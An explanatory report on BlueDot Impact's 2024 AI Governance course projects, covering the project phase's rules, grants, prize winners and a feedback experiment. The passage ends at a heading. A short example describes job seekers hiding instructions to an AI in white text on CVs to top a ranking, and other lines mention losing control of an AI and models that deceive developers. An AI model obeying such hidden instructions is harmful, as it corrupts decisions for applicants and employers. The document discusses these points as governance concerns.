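# Participant projects and written work from BlueDot Impact's AI Governance course

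## How did the project phase work?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses on the risks of powerful new technologies, mainly artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. According to its *About us* page, it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, became an organisation in 2022 and has since trained more than 10,000 people. For several years it ran its AI courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals, which had its own website, where BlueDot Impact showed the best projects of 2024.

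AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and international agreements that might steer how people develop and use AI. BlueDot designed a new course on it in 2023. By 2024 the course lasted twelve weeks, at about five hours a week, so that people could take it alongside a job. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Course*, participants spent eight weeks reading, doing exercises and meeting for two hours by video call in cohorts of about six people, with a facilitator leading the discussion. In the remaining four weeks, the project phase, each participant made something of their own. Nobody had to pay, but BlueDot put its costs at roughly £600 per participant and invited contributions at the end. The 2026 course, BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance*, has six units and no project phase.

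Projects were still fairly new to BlueDot in 2024. The outline of BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* lists "Projects" as the ninth and last unit, after one on career advice. One participant's notes, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, show a project track on "field building" (bringing people and organisations into a field) that started in week 9, so at least some of that year's participants seem to have worked within a theme. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* describes the project weeks of its February 2023 course on AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend, as "totally unstructured and not helpful". It describes the projects in an October 2023 pandemics course much more favourably. Neither course was on governance, and BlueDot was assessing its own work, but the early trouble may explain why its 2024 instructions focus so much on scope and pace.

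### One participant's route through the April 2024 round

*Announcing the AI Governance Project Phase* (Drago, 2024) set out the timetable on 24 May for people finishing the taught part of the course. Every cohort was to hold session 8 in the week of 2 June. Groups BlueDot called lead cohorts took a week off first so that everybody would start their projects together.

Before session 8, participants brainstormed project ideas using prompts in the week's exercises and had to choose one to bring to their cohort. In the session, the cohort and facilitator critiqued the idea and tried to improve it. BlueDot then sent out a project details form, where participants briefly described their plans so that staff could offer guidance. Anyone who wanted to work with a partner said so on the form, and BlueDot would put the two in the same cohort. It allowed joint projects as long as everyone in the group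 contributed and learned, but it expected most people to work alone.

Participants worked on their projects in sessions 9 to 12. There was almost no reading, and the weekly meeting was shortened to between thirty minutes and an hour, which the cohort spent on feedback. The general course page described meetings of one to two hours and a new cohort of people with similar projects. Drago's version is probably what happened, because Drago was writing for this round in particular and told participants that they would stay in their existing cohort by default. At five hours a week, participants had about twenty hours in total, including two to four hours of meetings. Most of Drago's advice makes sense given how little time that is for original policy research.

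The deadline was 22 July. If the sessions kept to one a week, session 12 fell in the week of 30 June, which left two to three weeks for finishing touches. Participants had to submit something other people could look at. If the project was a website or a paper, they could submit it directly; otherwise they submitted a blog post or video that explained it. BlueDot then encouraged them to publish on LinkedIn, a personal website or elsewhere. Drago recommended using their real names, presumably because a portfolio piece is of little use without one, but they could also publish anonymously or under a pseudonym.

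The round was due to end with an event where participants would discuss their work in small groups and BlueDot would announce the winners and hand out prizes. Participants who submitted a project also earned a certificate, separate from the one for the taught weeks.

BlueDot Impact's *Case for Support*, a fundraising document from June 2024, describes a plan to shorten the project phase to an intensive weekend hackathon, to see whether people would engage more and do more afterwards. The governance course seems to have kept its four-week project phase, since BlueDot gives that length for projects in the next round, which began in August.

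### The advice and the reasons for it

Drago told participants to write down only one primary deliverable and then ask whether they could make it simpler. They might finish nothing if they started with a broad project, and they could expand a small one if they finished early. Drago also told participants with several ideas to pick one and keep the others for after the course, because four weeks was too short to do two well.

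Drago warned most plainly against spending all four weeks on planning and reading. To avoid this, participants were to have an "executable outline", a plan definite enough to start work from, by session 9, and to show it to their cohort, the course's Slack workspace, friends whose judgement they trusted, and members of their intended audience. Drago thought people learned more from several rough versions than from one attempt at a perfect one.

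Between sessions 8 and 9, participants ran what Drago called rapid tests, which were quick checks on whether their ideas could work at all. A participant whose test revealed a serious obstacle was supposed to consider changing direction then. Drago strongly discouraged major changes after session 9. If an idea looked plausible after the test but failed later, the participant had learned something that other people might not know, and Drago counted "an analysis of why something might be harder than it looks" as a useful result. Discouraging late changes was sensible, because a new project begun with ten hours left would probably be worse than an honest account of why the old one got stuck.

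Participants could bring a project they had already begun only by exception, if it was as relevant as any other and would still produce something to submit after session 12. BlueDot also discouraged them from planning their next career move as their project. Drago's phrase "in this iteration" suggests that earlier rounds had been more relaxed about such plans. The preference for a product over a plan fits Drago's reasons for including projects. The taught weeks surveyed the whole field, and a project let participants learn one narrow part of it well and gave them something to show an employer.

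The rest of the advice was for participants to block out hours in their calendars, work alongside others if that suited them, and ask for help early. One of the Slack channels for asking for help was called "dumb-questions-encouraged".

### Five suggested projects

For people without an idea of their own, Drago wrote up five, and hoped that most readers would treat them as templates.

The most ambitious idea was to imagine a good future with AI in one sector. Drago thought the existing writing on positive futures was often poor and close to utopian, which left policymakers without a clear picture of what they were aiming for. The participant would use published forecasts of AI progress over, say, ten years to work out what those capabilities could do for the sector, then design a narrow policy to help bring that future about or test an existing proposal against the same goal. Combining a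 forecast, a sector study and a policy proposal in twenty hours is hard to reconcile with the advice to keep things simple.

Another idea concerned policies that scale with AI capabilities. It built on adaptation, or preparing society to cope with a dangerous capability as it develops. Drago's example was the risk that language models might help someone make a biological weapon, which many scientists thought would grow as the models improved. A participant could look at proposals to limit access to DNA manufacturing equipment, or to make laboratories check who their customers are, and ask which are worth having now and which only once AI systems pass a defined threshold.

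Of the suggested projects, only the policy tracker would produce a piece of software. Drago found most existing AI policy trackers hard to navigate, and often either too dense or too thin on what each measure contained. The participant would choose a country, or one strand of AI policy across several countries, and draw entries from a reputable, regularly updated source. They would then have a language model summarise each entry against fixed criteria and put the result on a website.

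The most conventional choice was a historical case study, written as a paper or blog post. Many people were calling for international governance of advanced AI, and there are precedents to learn from. Drago named the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Trade Organization and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose structure, authority or membership might serve as models. Drago also listed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Cold War arms limitation talks as alternatives.

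The remaining idea, regional AI law, is the easiest to follow from question to finished product. Specialists had thoroughly studied national proposals in the US, the UK, the EU and China, but had paid less attention to state and regional laws. Colorado had recently become the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, and many experts expected other states to copy it. Drago suggested that participants could study one proposal's effects across different areas, compare how several proposals treat a single risk, compare a regional proposal with a national one to find the gap the regional drafters wanted to fill, or draw lessons for policymakers elsewhere.

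Suppose a participant chooses the comparison with a national proposal. The idea for session 8 might be a single question, such as which duties Colorado's law places on AI developers that a particular federal bill leaves out, with one blog post as the deliverable. Others in the cohort might ask who would read it or suggest covering only one kind of duty. In the week before session 9, the participant runs the rapid test, which could be an evening spent reading the two texts side by side to see whether they overlap enough to compare. If they don't, the participant can pick another bill. If they do, the outline for session 9 lists each duty with a line on what each text requires. The participant spends the following weeks drafting, showing the draft to the cohort and ideally to someone who works on state policy, and rewriting. If the participant finds in week 11 that the two texts define "developer"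 too differently for a clean comparison, they can still submit a post explaining why.

### Grants and prizes

Adam Jones announced small project grants on BlueDot Impact's *Blog* on 26 April 2024. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, an application took most people under fifteen minutes, and BlueDot aimed to answer within two working days. It expected most grants to be between £50 and £1,000, with the larger sums usually going to projects that already had promising early results. For a governance project, a grant might pay for paywalled articles, a conference ticket, website hosting or recruiting people for an experiment. It would not usually pay for the participant's time, a laptop, meals or childcare.

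BlueDot meant the grants for people who could not otherwise afford what their project needed, but it paid them as reimbursements. Participants got written approval, spent the money, and then claimed it back, with a deadline of 1 August for governance projects. Someone without spare cash would still have had to find the money first. A programme of the same name continued after the project phase and grew a great deal. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* now lists a maximum of $20,000 and a total of $4.3 million across 1,359 grants.

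In May, Drago promised prizes for the best projects, with details to follow. The main award, "Outstanding Governance Project", had three winners, including *Template for modular AI law* (Cucerzan, 2024). The board game *Race to AGI* (Abecassis, 2024) won "Best Interactive Deliverable", and *Global AI Regulations Hub* (John, 2024), an interactive map of regulations, was runner-up. Another category was "Best Governance Explainer". BlueDot kept at least the first two categories for the August round, when the main prize again had three winners. The prize labels on its newer website can mislead. *Safety Haven* (Duus, 2024), for example, is labelled "1st Place" with no category, but it did not necessarily beat every other project, because there were several categories and the top prize had three winners.

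The prize amounts that BlueDot published are for its alignment course, a separate programme with its own prizes. For the March 2024 round, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment project prize categories* offered £200 for the best project in some categories and £100 in others, with £50 for certain runners-up and smaller prizes such as books. One of the £200 awards was for "Best AI governance project". To win it, an alignment participant had to make significant progress on a particular governance measure by doing new research, building a tool the measure would need, or planning exactly how to put it into practice. Another £200 award was for a game, simulation, website or similar interactive tool that conveyed an important idea accessibly. *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories* (Jones, 2024) reduced the interactive award to £100 and kept the governance award at £200.

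The governance course's prizes were probably about the same size, though this is a guess based on the same organisation running both courses that year and using one of the category names in both. If so, a winner earned about ten pounds an hour for twenty hours of work and most participants earned nothing, so the money was very unlikely to be the main reason to take part.

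## What did the prize-winning projects argue or build?

The prize-winning projects of the April and August 2024 rounds included policy papers, reference tools and a board game. BlueDot usually published a summary or excerpt of each and linked to the full submission. Megan Cucerzan (April) and Aaron Roberts (August) each shared the main prize with two other projects, which BlueDot's pages on Cucerzan and Roberts don't name. The winner of the August prize for interactive work, for which Matt Ramirez was runner-up, is also unnamed. At least five winners are hard to trace, and they may have been quite different from the seven prize-winning projects that are easy to find.

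### Policy and legal research

In the April round, Ella Duus argued for an antitrust "safe haven", a legal guarantee that AI companies could work together on safety research without breaking competition law. The paper won "Best Policy Governance Project", which BlueDot's newer website lists as "1st Place" without explanation.

Competition law exists because rivals can often profit by agreeing not to compete. If two shops settle on the same price, neither has to worry that the other will undercut it, and customers pay more. Agreements to divide up customers or to sell less have the same effect. American courts treat the most blatant agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason behind them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

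Suppose three AI labs agree to hold back their next models until all of them pass the same biosecurity test. Customers get the models later, and no lab can win business by releasing early. A court might well see this as rivals agreeing to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) raises this concern first when it discusses safety collaboration. A good motive is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous construction, because the rule of reason does not allow the defence that competition itself is bad. Milder forms of cooperation carry some risk too, since labs that compare unpublished test results may learn what their rivals are building and when they plan to release it.

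Duus thought many well-meant collaborations would probably get companies into trouble with regulators. With a safe haven, companies could stop racing to the bottom on safety and pool their resources. Duus credited an earlier version of the idea to Luke Muehlhauser and described the paper as exploratory, leaving the definitive legal and economic analysis to others. In it, Duus asked whether developers should worry about antitrust regulators at all, how the law would affect particular collaborations, and how a safe haven should work.

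The main weakness is that Duus defines "AI safety research" too broadly for a legal test. The definition covers any research that contributes to the safe and beneficial development of AI, including work on ethics and governance. Duus kept it broad to avoid taking sides between research communities, which is reasonable in a paper. But training a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Under this definition, rivals could share much of their commercial research and call it safety research.

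Duus may also have overestimated how much a safe haven would help. It would let companies cooperate, but it wouldn't give the leading company a reason to wait for the others. Companies have also managed some cooperation without one. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published joint safety research meant to find blind spots in each other's internal testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, although testing a rival's model is legally much safer than agreeing to delay your own.

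Since Duus wrote, a 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has argued that legal uncertainty is enough to deter companies from cooperating on safety. It suggested that Congress could write a safe harbour into existing law or copy the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US competition law, could also promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. This would be quicker than legislation but weaker, because it wouldn't bind courts or prevent private lawsuits. A later Lawfare article by the same author called a coordinated pause in AI development possibly the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A safe haven narrow enough to reassure regulators would therefore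 probably exclude a pause, the agreement that people worried about a race want most.

The official position is now less clear than when Duus submitted the paper. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said the US should be a giant in AI, but that companies still had to obey the law when sharing information and collaborating. In May, while the agencies were taking comments on new guidelines, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity.

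Cucerzan proposed a template for AI legislation because legislatures take years to pass laws, while AI changes in months. The template has three layers. A core "AI Act", unrelated to the EU law of the same name, sets out principles. Regulations under it sort AI systems by risk. Each risk category has a set of "AI clauses", policy tools that stay inactive until needed and can change or lapse quickly.

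One example is software that ranks job applications. The core act might state that automated decisions must treat people fairly, a rule that would rarely change. The regulations would probably put hiring software in a high-risk category, because a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. One clause already in force for that category might require developers to check whether their tools rank men and women differently. If job seekers discovered that they could get to the top of the list by hiding instructions to the AI in white text on their CVs, the regulator could switch on a dormant clause that makes developers test for hidden instructions. It could switch the clause off once the trick no longer worked. Neither step would require amending the act or moving hiring software to another category.

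Because clauses attach to whole risk categories, the new testing duty in this example would also apply to every other system in the same category as hiring software, including systems that don't process CVs. The regulator could avoid this by creating smaller categories, but with enough of them the template would turn back into a long list of rules for particular products.

A larger drawback is unpredictability. A developer planning a product two years ahead would have to guess which clauses will be switched on at launch. Companies would also have good reason to lobby whoever controls the switches. *Between Regulatory Fixity and Flexibility in the EU AI Act* (Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund, 2024) finds a similar trade-off in the Act, which gets its flexibility from voluntary codes, technical standards and secondary legislation. The paper concludes that a law on such a fast-moving subject has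 to be flexible, but that flexibility makes it harder to know what the law requires.

The EU comparison also shows that Cucerzan was right to single out the switchable clauses as the template's real innovation. The EU's act already sorts systems by risk and has a procedure for amending its list of high-risk uses. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes it as potentially one of the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws. According to the same work, companies fear that if they test a product in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised testing scheme, they could still face penalties under other laws, such as the one on medical devices. The switchable clauses would inherit this problem, because switching off a clause in an AI law would leave medical device rules in force.

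The winning project by Roberts looked for lessons for AI red-teaming in gain-of-function research. Very little else about it is public, and BlueDot's page on the project gives only the title and the prize, so the lessons are unknown. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, for instance by trying to get dangerous instructions out of it, so that the developer can fix weaknesses before someone else exploits them. Gain-of-function research in virology gives a virus new or stronger abilities in order to study them. In both fields, people may produce dangerous knowledge while trying to prevent harm, and somebody has to decide who may do the work and who sees the results. One difference is that a laboratory can keep a virus contained, whereas red-teamers often test a model that the public is already using.

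### Explainers and tools

Simon Jarvers won "Best Governance Explainer" in the August round with AI ACTion, a tool for organisations that have to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act sets out duties in general terms, and an engineer told that a system needs "data governance" may not know what to do. The tool connects each legal requirement to actions an organisation could take. For hiring software, data governance might include recording where the CVs in the training data came from and checking whether any group of applicants is missing.

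Jarvers limited the tool to the Act's essential requirements for high-risk systems and warned that it was not a complete compliance procedure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Explorer*, those requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. Separate sections of the Act set the rules for deciding whether a system is high-risk and require providers of such systems to run a quality management system, keep logs, correct faults and cooperate with the authorities, so a company could carry out every action in the tool and still break the law.

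The gap Jarvers had picked was still open more than a year later. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* that there were few concrete ways to translate the Act's requirements into checks that someone could carry out, and that this left some member states less ready than others. Any such translation also has to keep up with changes to the law. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to simplify it as part of a wider package. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study based on 15 interviews and a workshop, looked at the practical obstacles to applying the Act and ways to simplify it without weakening its protections. Under the revised timetable in Thales' *The EU AI Act*, the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery,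 start in August 2028, a year later than the original law provided.

Angela John, the runner-up for interactive work in the April round, made a map of AI regulations around the world. (BlueDot's newer page lists the round as August, but BlueDot published the original page on 28 August 2024, too soon after the August course began for it to have produced projects.) According to John's longer account, the map covers proposed bills as well as laws in force. It takes live data from LegiScan, which follows bills in American legislatures, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital policy internationally. BlueDot had suggested a similar policy tracker to participants. John wanted to spare people the expensive subscriptions and hours of searching normally needed to keep up with AI regulation.

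John built the map by "vibe coding", which means telling an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do and letting it write the code. This was the most meaningful part of the project for John, who had no traditional engineering background, because people who work on policy could now make their own tools without waiting for engineers. The term only became common in 2025, so John's account must be later than the prize. The map that BlueDot judged in 2024 may have been simpler than the one John describes.

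Many trackers go out of date because their makers stop updating them, a problem that live data solves. *AI Regulation Map* describes a similar map that Ria, a software engineer, began as the final project of another course in 2024. Ria left it untouched until 2026, then set up automatic monthly updates. But an automatic map also misses whatever its sources miss. Even the *Global AI Legislation Tracker* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, leaves out some jurisdictions and initiatives because there are too many to cover.

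The bigger weakness of maps like John's is that they make very different policies look alike. *I built an interactive map of global AI policy*, published in the newsletter humanactually, cites an OECD count of over a thousand AI policy initiatives in more than 70 countries, and a Stanford count of only 40-odd countries with laws specifically on AI. Many of those initiatives are presumably unenforceable strategies or guidelines. John's map helps by separating bills from laws, but someone still has to read the enacted laws to judge which ones will change what companies do.

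Ramirez wanted to make reading laws easier with GovSearch, a chatbot that answers questions about legislation. A language model on its own relies on its training, so its answers may miss recent bills or include made-up ones that sound right. GovSearch first looks up relevant text and then has OpenAI's GPT-4 write an answer based on it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

In a typical system of this kind, the developer first cuts the legislation into short passages. A program then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, so that passages with similar meanings end up close together. When a user asks a question, the program turns that into numbers as well and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

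$$\text{similarity}(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how retrieval works. Suppose the question is whether a landlord can use software to turn down a tenant, and its embedding is (0.6, 0.8). A passage on "automated decision systems in residential screening" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and one on software procurement has (1, 0). The screening passage scores 0.96 and the procurement passage 0.6, so the system retrieves the screening passage, even though it contains neither "landlord" nor "software". A search for those exact words would have found the procurement passage instead. The system then adds the best few passages to the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer.

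Closeness in meaning is a poor guide to which law applies, though. Bills in different states, and successive drafts of the same bill, often have nearly identical wording and therefore nearly identical embeddings. The system may retrieve a relevant sentence from the wrong state's bill, or a general rule without the exception that appears ten pages later. The model can also misread a correctly retrieved passage.

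Ramirez was open about this and invited people to break the app and make it hallucinate, reasoning that watching AI fail is a good way to understand why it needs governance. This approach works quite well as a lesson about AI, but the app is more worrying as a legal research tool, because the people who most need a plain-language answer are the least likely to notice a wrong one.

### A board game about the race to AGI

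David Abecassis won the April prize for interactive work with *Race to AGI*, a game in which players run American frontier AI labs and compete for prestige and income. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.) Players can fall behind one another, lose out to foreign adversaries, lose control of their labs to the US government, or lose control of an AI that no longer does what its makers want.

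Abecassis wanted players to feel the pressure that real labs face. A lab with a better chatbot or coding assistant earns more money and prestige, which attract investors and talented staff and give the lab more influence over regulation. All of this helps it build the next product. Time and computing power spent on keeping an AI under control, or on protecting it from foreign hackers, can't be spent on the product. A player may know that security matters and still put it off for a turn because another player is about to pull ahead. Duus's paper starts from the same problem, and it would be natural for players to try the kind of agreement Duus wanted to protect.

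The model for *Race to AGI* was *Daybreak*, a 2023 board game in which players act as governments working together to stop climate change. Abecassis found that its crowdfunding campaign had raised $450,015 from 8,977 backers by October 2022, or about $50 each, and that *The New York Times* and other major publications had covered the game. This shows that a serious game about a policy problem can find an audience, but not that players learned anything or changed their minds. *Daybreak* is also cooperative, while *Race to AGI* sets players against each other. That suits a game about a race, but it makes the success of *Daybreak* only weak evidence that people would want to play *Race to AGI*.

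Other people had already turned AI competition into a game. A group of academics has been developing *Intelligence Rising* since 2019, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the game's years of simulations supported fears that a race would push companies towards unsafe technology. That conclusion, like any similar one from *Race to AGI*, should be treated with some caution. If a designer rewards players for getting ahead and makes safety a disadvantage, most players will neglect safety. A game like this can teach players what a race feels like, but the designer has assumed from the start that there is a race.

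University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a 2026 working paper by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who built a mathematical model of companies racing to develop AGI. Their results also depend on their assumptions, but the problem is milder because they have to write every assumption down, so a critic can change one and see whether the model still predicts a race. Players could do something similar with *Race to AGI* by changing a rule, such as the reward for releasing first, and playing again.

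## What became of the projects, and did the phase help?

BlueDot encouraged participants to publish, but few governance projects seem to have reached the sites where people in AI safety usually share their work. The main sites are the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement; LessWrong, an older forum with many AI researchers among its readers; and arXiv, where scientists post papers. Only one piece on these sites is easy to link to the course from what its author says. Others may well exist, but pseudonymous work and posts on LinkedIn or personal websites are harder to find, and anyone who turned a project into a longer paper a year later had little reason to mention the course.

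A project on a governance topic may not have come from this course. *Compute governance literature review* is a white paper on LessWrong about regulating AI by tracking the chips used to train it, but its author prepared it for BlueDot's alignment course.

### A comparison of three companies' safety frameworks

The project that did reach the EA Forum is *I read every major AI lab's safety plan* by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse. It was the runner-up for the explainer prize that Jarvers won in the August round. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a framework for handling catastrophic risks from their models. Hastings-Woodhouse had followed AI safety for almost two years without reading any of the frameworks in full, and wrote a summary of them for people with no background.

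All three companies tested a model for dangerous capabilities, put it in a risk category according to the results, and applied the safeguards for that category. They all looked at whether a model could help build weapons of mass destruction, act autonomously or speed up AI research, or assist a serious cyberattack. However, Anthropic had not set a level of cyber capability that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI also tracked persuasion. A model's overall rating at OpenAI was its highest rating in any category, so a model rated "medium" on persuasion and "low" on everything else was "medium" overall.

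The companies were fairly specific about how often they would test. OpenAI promised tests whenever "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had more than doubled. Anthropic promised them after a fourfold increase and DeepMind after a sixfold one. If a company raised effective compute a hundredfold in small steps, OpenAI's rule would require about six rounds of tests, Anthropic's three and DeepMind's two. The real gap might be smaller, because Anthropic also promised to test after six months of progress in fine-tuning, and DeepMind after three. But none of the companies had decided which tests they would run on future models.

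The main complaint in Hastings-Woodhouse's post was that the frameworks were closer to a "plan to make a plan". A real plan would name the tests and their dates, state which score triggers which safeguard, and give evidence that both the test and the safeguard work. A company could reply that if it chose its tests years ahead, it would probably choose the wrong ones. That is a decent excuse for being vague about distant capabilities, but it is less convincing for ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's framework that the company had not yet defined, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought models might reach it as early as 2025.

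Hastings-Woodhouse also asked what Anthropic meant by keeping risks "below acceptable levels", and contrasted a US nuclear safety target of less than a one-in-a-million chance of core damage per year with Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong. The nuclear figure looks like a mistake, because the US regulator's usual benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 a year, and one in a million is its guideline for a large release of radiation. The gap is enormous either way, but the comparison is not quite like for like, since Amodei's estimate covers AI from all developers, not only the models Anthropic builds under its own policy. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledged this, and objected mostly to the reassuring tone of documents whose sponsors were very unsure in private, and sometimes in public.

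The last argument concerned a footnote in Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to set its safeguards aside if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without adequate ones. Hastings-Woodhouse thought this was logical and gave Anthropic credit for admitting it. But a cautious company is more likely to fall behind, and the footnote then lets it abandon its caution. This argument has lasted better than the rest of the post because it depends on competition between the companies rather than the wording of one year's documents. Duus and Abecassis had built their April projects around the same problem.

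The post drew only two comments on the EA Forum. One was a summary that the forum's staff had generated automatically. The other, apparently referring to the footnote, was a reader's objection that the wording was so vague that companies would use it whenever they wanted.

Hastings-Woodhouse kept working on the piece after the course, and a later version on Substack includes a February 2025 update on DeepMind's revised framework. DeepMind had added thresholds for models that might deceive their developers. It also now required a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough, before each deployment of a model that reached a new threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse liked the safety cases but doubted that DeepMind's new language about sharing information with governments and other organisations would lead to much coordination.

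All three companies revised their frameworks in 2025, so much of the original comparison is now out of date. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), from the explanatory website AISafety.info, covers the newer versions. Its title on the EA Forum, *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, is similar to the earlier post's, which suggests that its writers knew that post, but there is no other sign of a connection.

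### Policy influence and careers

BlueDot Impact wrote on its governance course page that top projects had led people to connect with policy teams in national governments, "or directly influence government policy". It named no project, government or policy, so outsiders have no case to check. The page advertised the April and August 2024 rounds, so BlueDot was probably describing earlier projects, not that year's prize winners.

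The claim could still be true. Connecting with a policy team might mean only a couple of emails, which a decent policy paper could plausibly lead to. Direct influence is harder to achieve in twenty hours, but BlueDot recruited policymakers to the course, and a civil servant who wrote a project about their own work could have used it right away. In that case, the project's influence would come largely from the author's existing job.

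Drago told participants that past projects had helped people get jobs, find opportunities and launch initiatives, again without examples. The testimonials that BlueDot Impact published don't give any either. Matthew Bradbury, a senior AI risk analyst in the UK government, called the course the first step in a career in AI safety and praised its introduction to the field and the people. Alexandra Souly of the UK AI Safety Institute credited the course with prompting a career change and providing the knowledge to win funding for further study. Both describe good outcomes from the course, but neither mentions a project.

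Among the prize winners, David Abecassis has the most relevant later career. According to *David Abecassis*, a staff biography from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Abecassis is a researcher at the nonprofit, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Before that, Abecassis studied competition between the US and China at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. The biography and BlueDot's project page don't refer to each other, but they almost certainly describe the same person. The BlueDot project was a prototype strategy game about AI labs and their foreign rivals, and the MIRI researcher used to design video games, specialised in quick prototypes of strategy games, and was the lead designer of *Teamfight Tactics* through its launch.

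It isn't clear that the board game led to the job. MIRI mentions neither the game nor the course, and gives no dates for MATS. Abecassis also had extensive game design experience and a strong portfolio before the project phase. The best evidence of any influence is that Abecassis wrote of becoming very interested in the race between leading labs during the course, which fits the later work on US-China competition. If the course did change the direction of Abecassis's career, the readings and discussions may have done so before the project began.

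The EA Forum post *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes "what next?" as the number one challenge for participants. Its author, who volunteers as a BlueDot facilitator and thinks highly of the courses, sees plenty of money going into courses and fellowships but few chances to do actual policy work. This is one facilitator's impression, and it may include cohorts on courses without projects, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that finishing a project usually led to further opportunities.

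### A randomised test of staff feedback

BlueDot ran one proper experiment on projects, in its June 2024 alignment course. Participants had five weeks for a project and began by submitting a proposal. Staff wanted to know whether their comments on the proposals were worth the considerable time they took, and they only had time to review about half of them anyway. Adam Jones reported the results in BlueDot Impact's *Does project proposal feedback result in better final projects?* (2024).

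BlueDot randomly chose half of the proposals it had received before 29 August to get staff feedback. It commented on 41 and not on the other 40, after excluding one project whose author had asked for comments before the draw. The feedback consisted of notes in the planning document and an overall comment on how to narrow the project or make it more novel or useful. Everybody still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator, so the experiment only measured what staff comments added.

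Judges later scored each submitted project from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality. They also sorted projects into low, moderate and high quality.

| Result | With staff feedback | Without staff feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 41 | 40 |
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| Rated high quality | 49% | 60% |
| Communication | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Relevance | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Research quality | 2.9 | 3.2 |
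| Total score | 12.5 | 12.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The total counts research quality twice:

$$\text{total} = \text{communication} + \text{relevance} + 2 \times \text{research quality}$$

For projects without staff feedback, this gives 3.2 + 3.1 + 6.4 = 12.7. For projects with feedback, it gives 12.4, which matches the published 12.5 allowing for rounding. The group with feedback scored lower overall because of the double weight. With equal weights, both groups would have scored 9.5, because the feedback group's higher communication score would have offset its lower research score.

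BlueDot Impact concluded that it should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. That's a sensible decision about staff time, but the experiment was too small to show that feedback has no effect. The percentages imply that 32 of 41 people submitted a project in one group and 34 of 40 in the other. The usual 95% margin of error on the gap between them is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{41} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{40}} \approx 0.17$$

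or 17 percentage points in either direction. The observed gap was 7 points against feedback, so the results are compatible with feedback lowering the submission rate by 24 points or raising it by 10. BlueDot would probably have been delighted with a 10-point rise. There was also little room to improve: with 85% of the comparison group submitting, nearly all of the 41 people who got feedback would have had to submit before the difference became significant.

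BlueDot described the quality figures as percentages of the projects submitted, but no whole number out of 32 rounds to 49%, and none out of 34 rounds to 60%. The figures do match 20 of the 41 proposals and 24 of the 40, so BlueDot seems to have counted projects that were never submitted as not high quality. As shares of submitted projects, the figures would be about 63% and 71%, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to 8. Both gaps are well within the margin of error.

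BlueDot seems to have used all the proposals as its denominator, which is better than using only the finished projects. Random selection made the two groups of proposals comparable, but feedback might have affected who gave up, so the people who finished could differ between the groups. Counting all the proposals avoids this problem, but it still affects the average scores because judges had nothing to score when somebody dropped out.

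BlueDot offered three explanations for the result but had not tested any of them. Participants may already have been getting enough good feedback from their cohorts and facilitators. Staff may have focused on ideas, while beginners' projects depend more on execution, such as finding the time and having the right skills. Or criticism at the start may have discouraged people.

Participants' comments in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024), published nine days later, make the second explanation the most plausible. People often got stuck on implementation and wanted help with research engineering, which comments on a proposal would not provide. Some found their cohort's feedback unhelpful because the other members worked in different areas or the sessions were too short, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. The discouragement theory fits the direction of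 the results, but chance alone could explain a gap this small.

### Why more people finished

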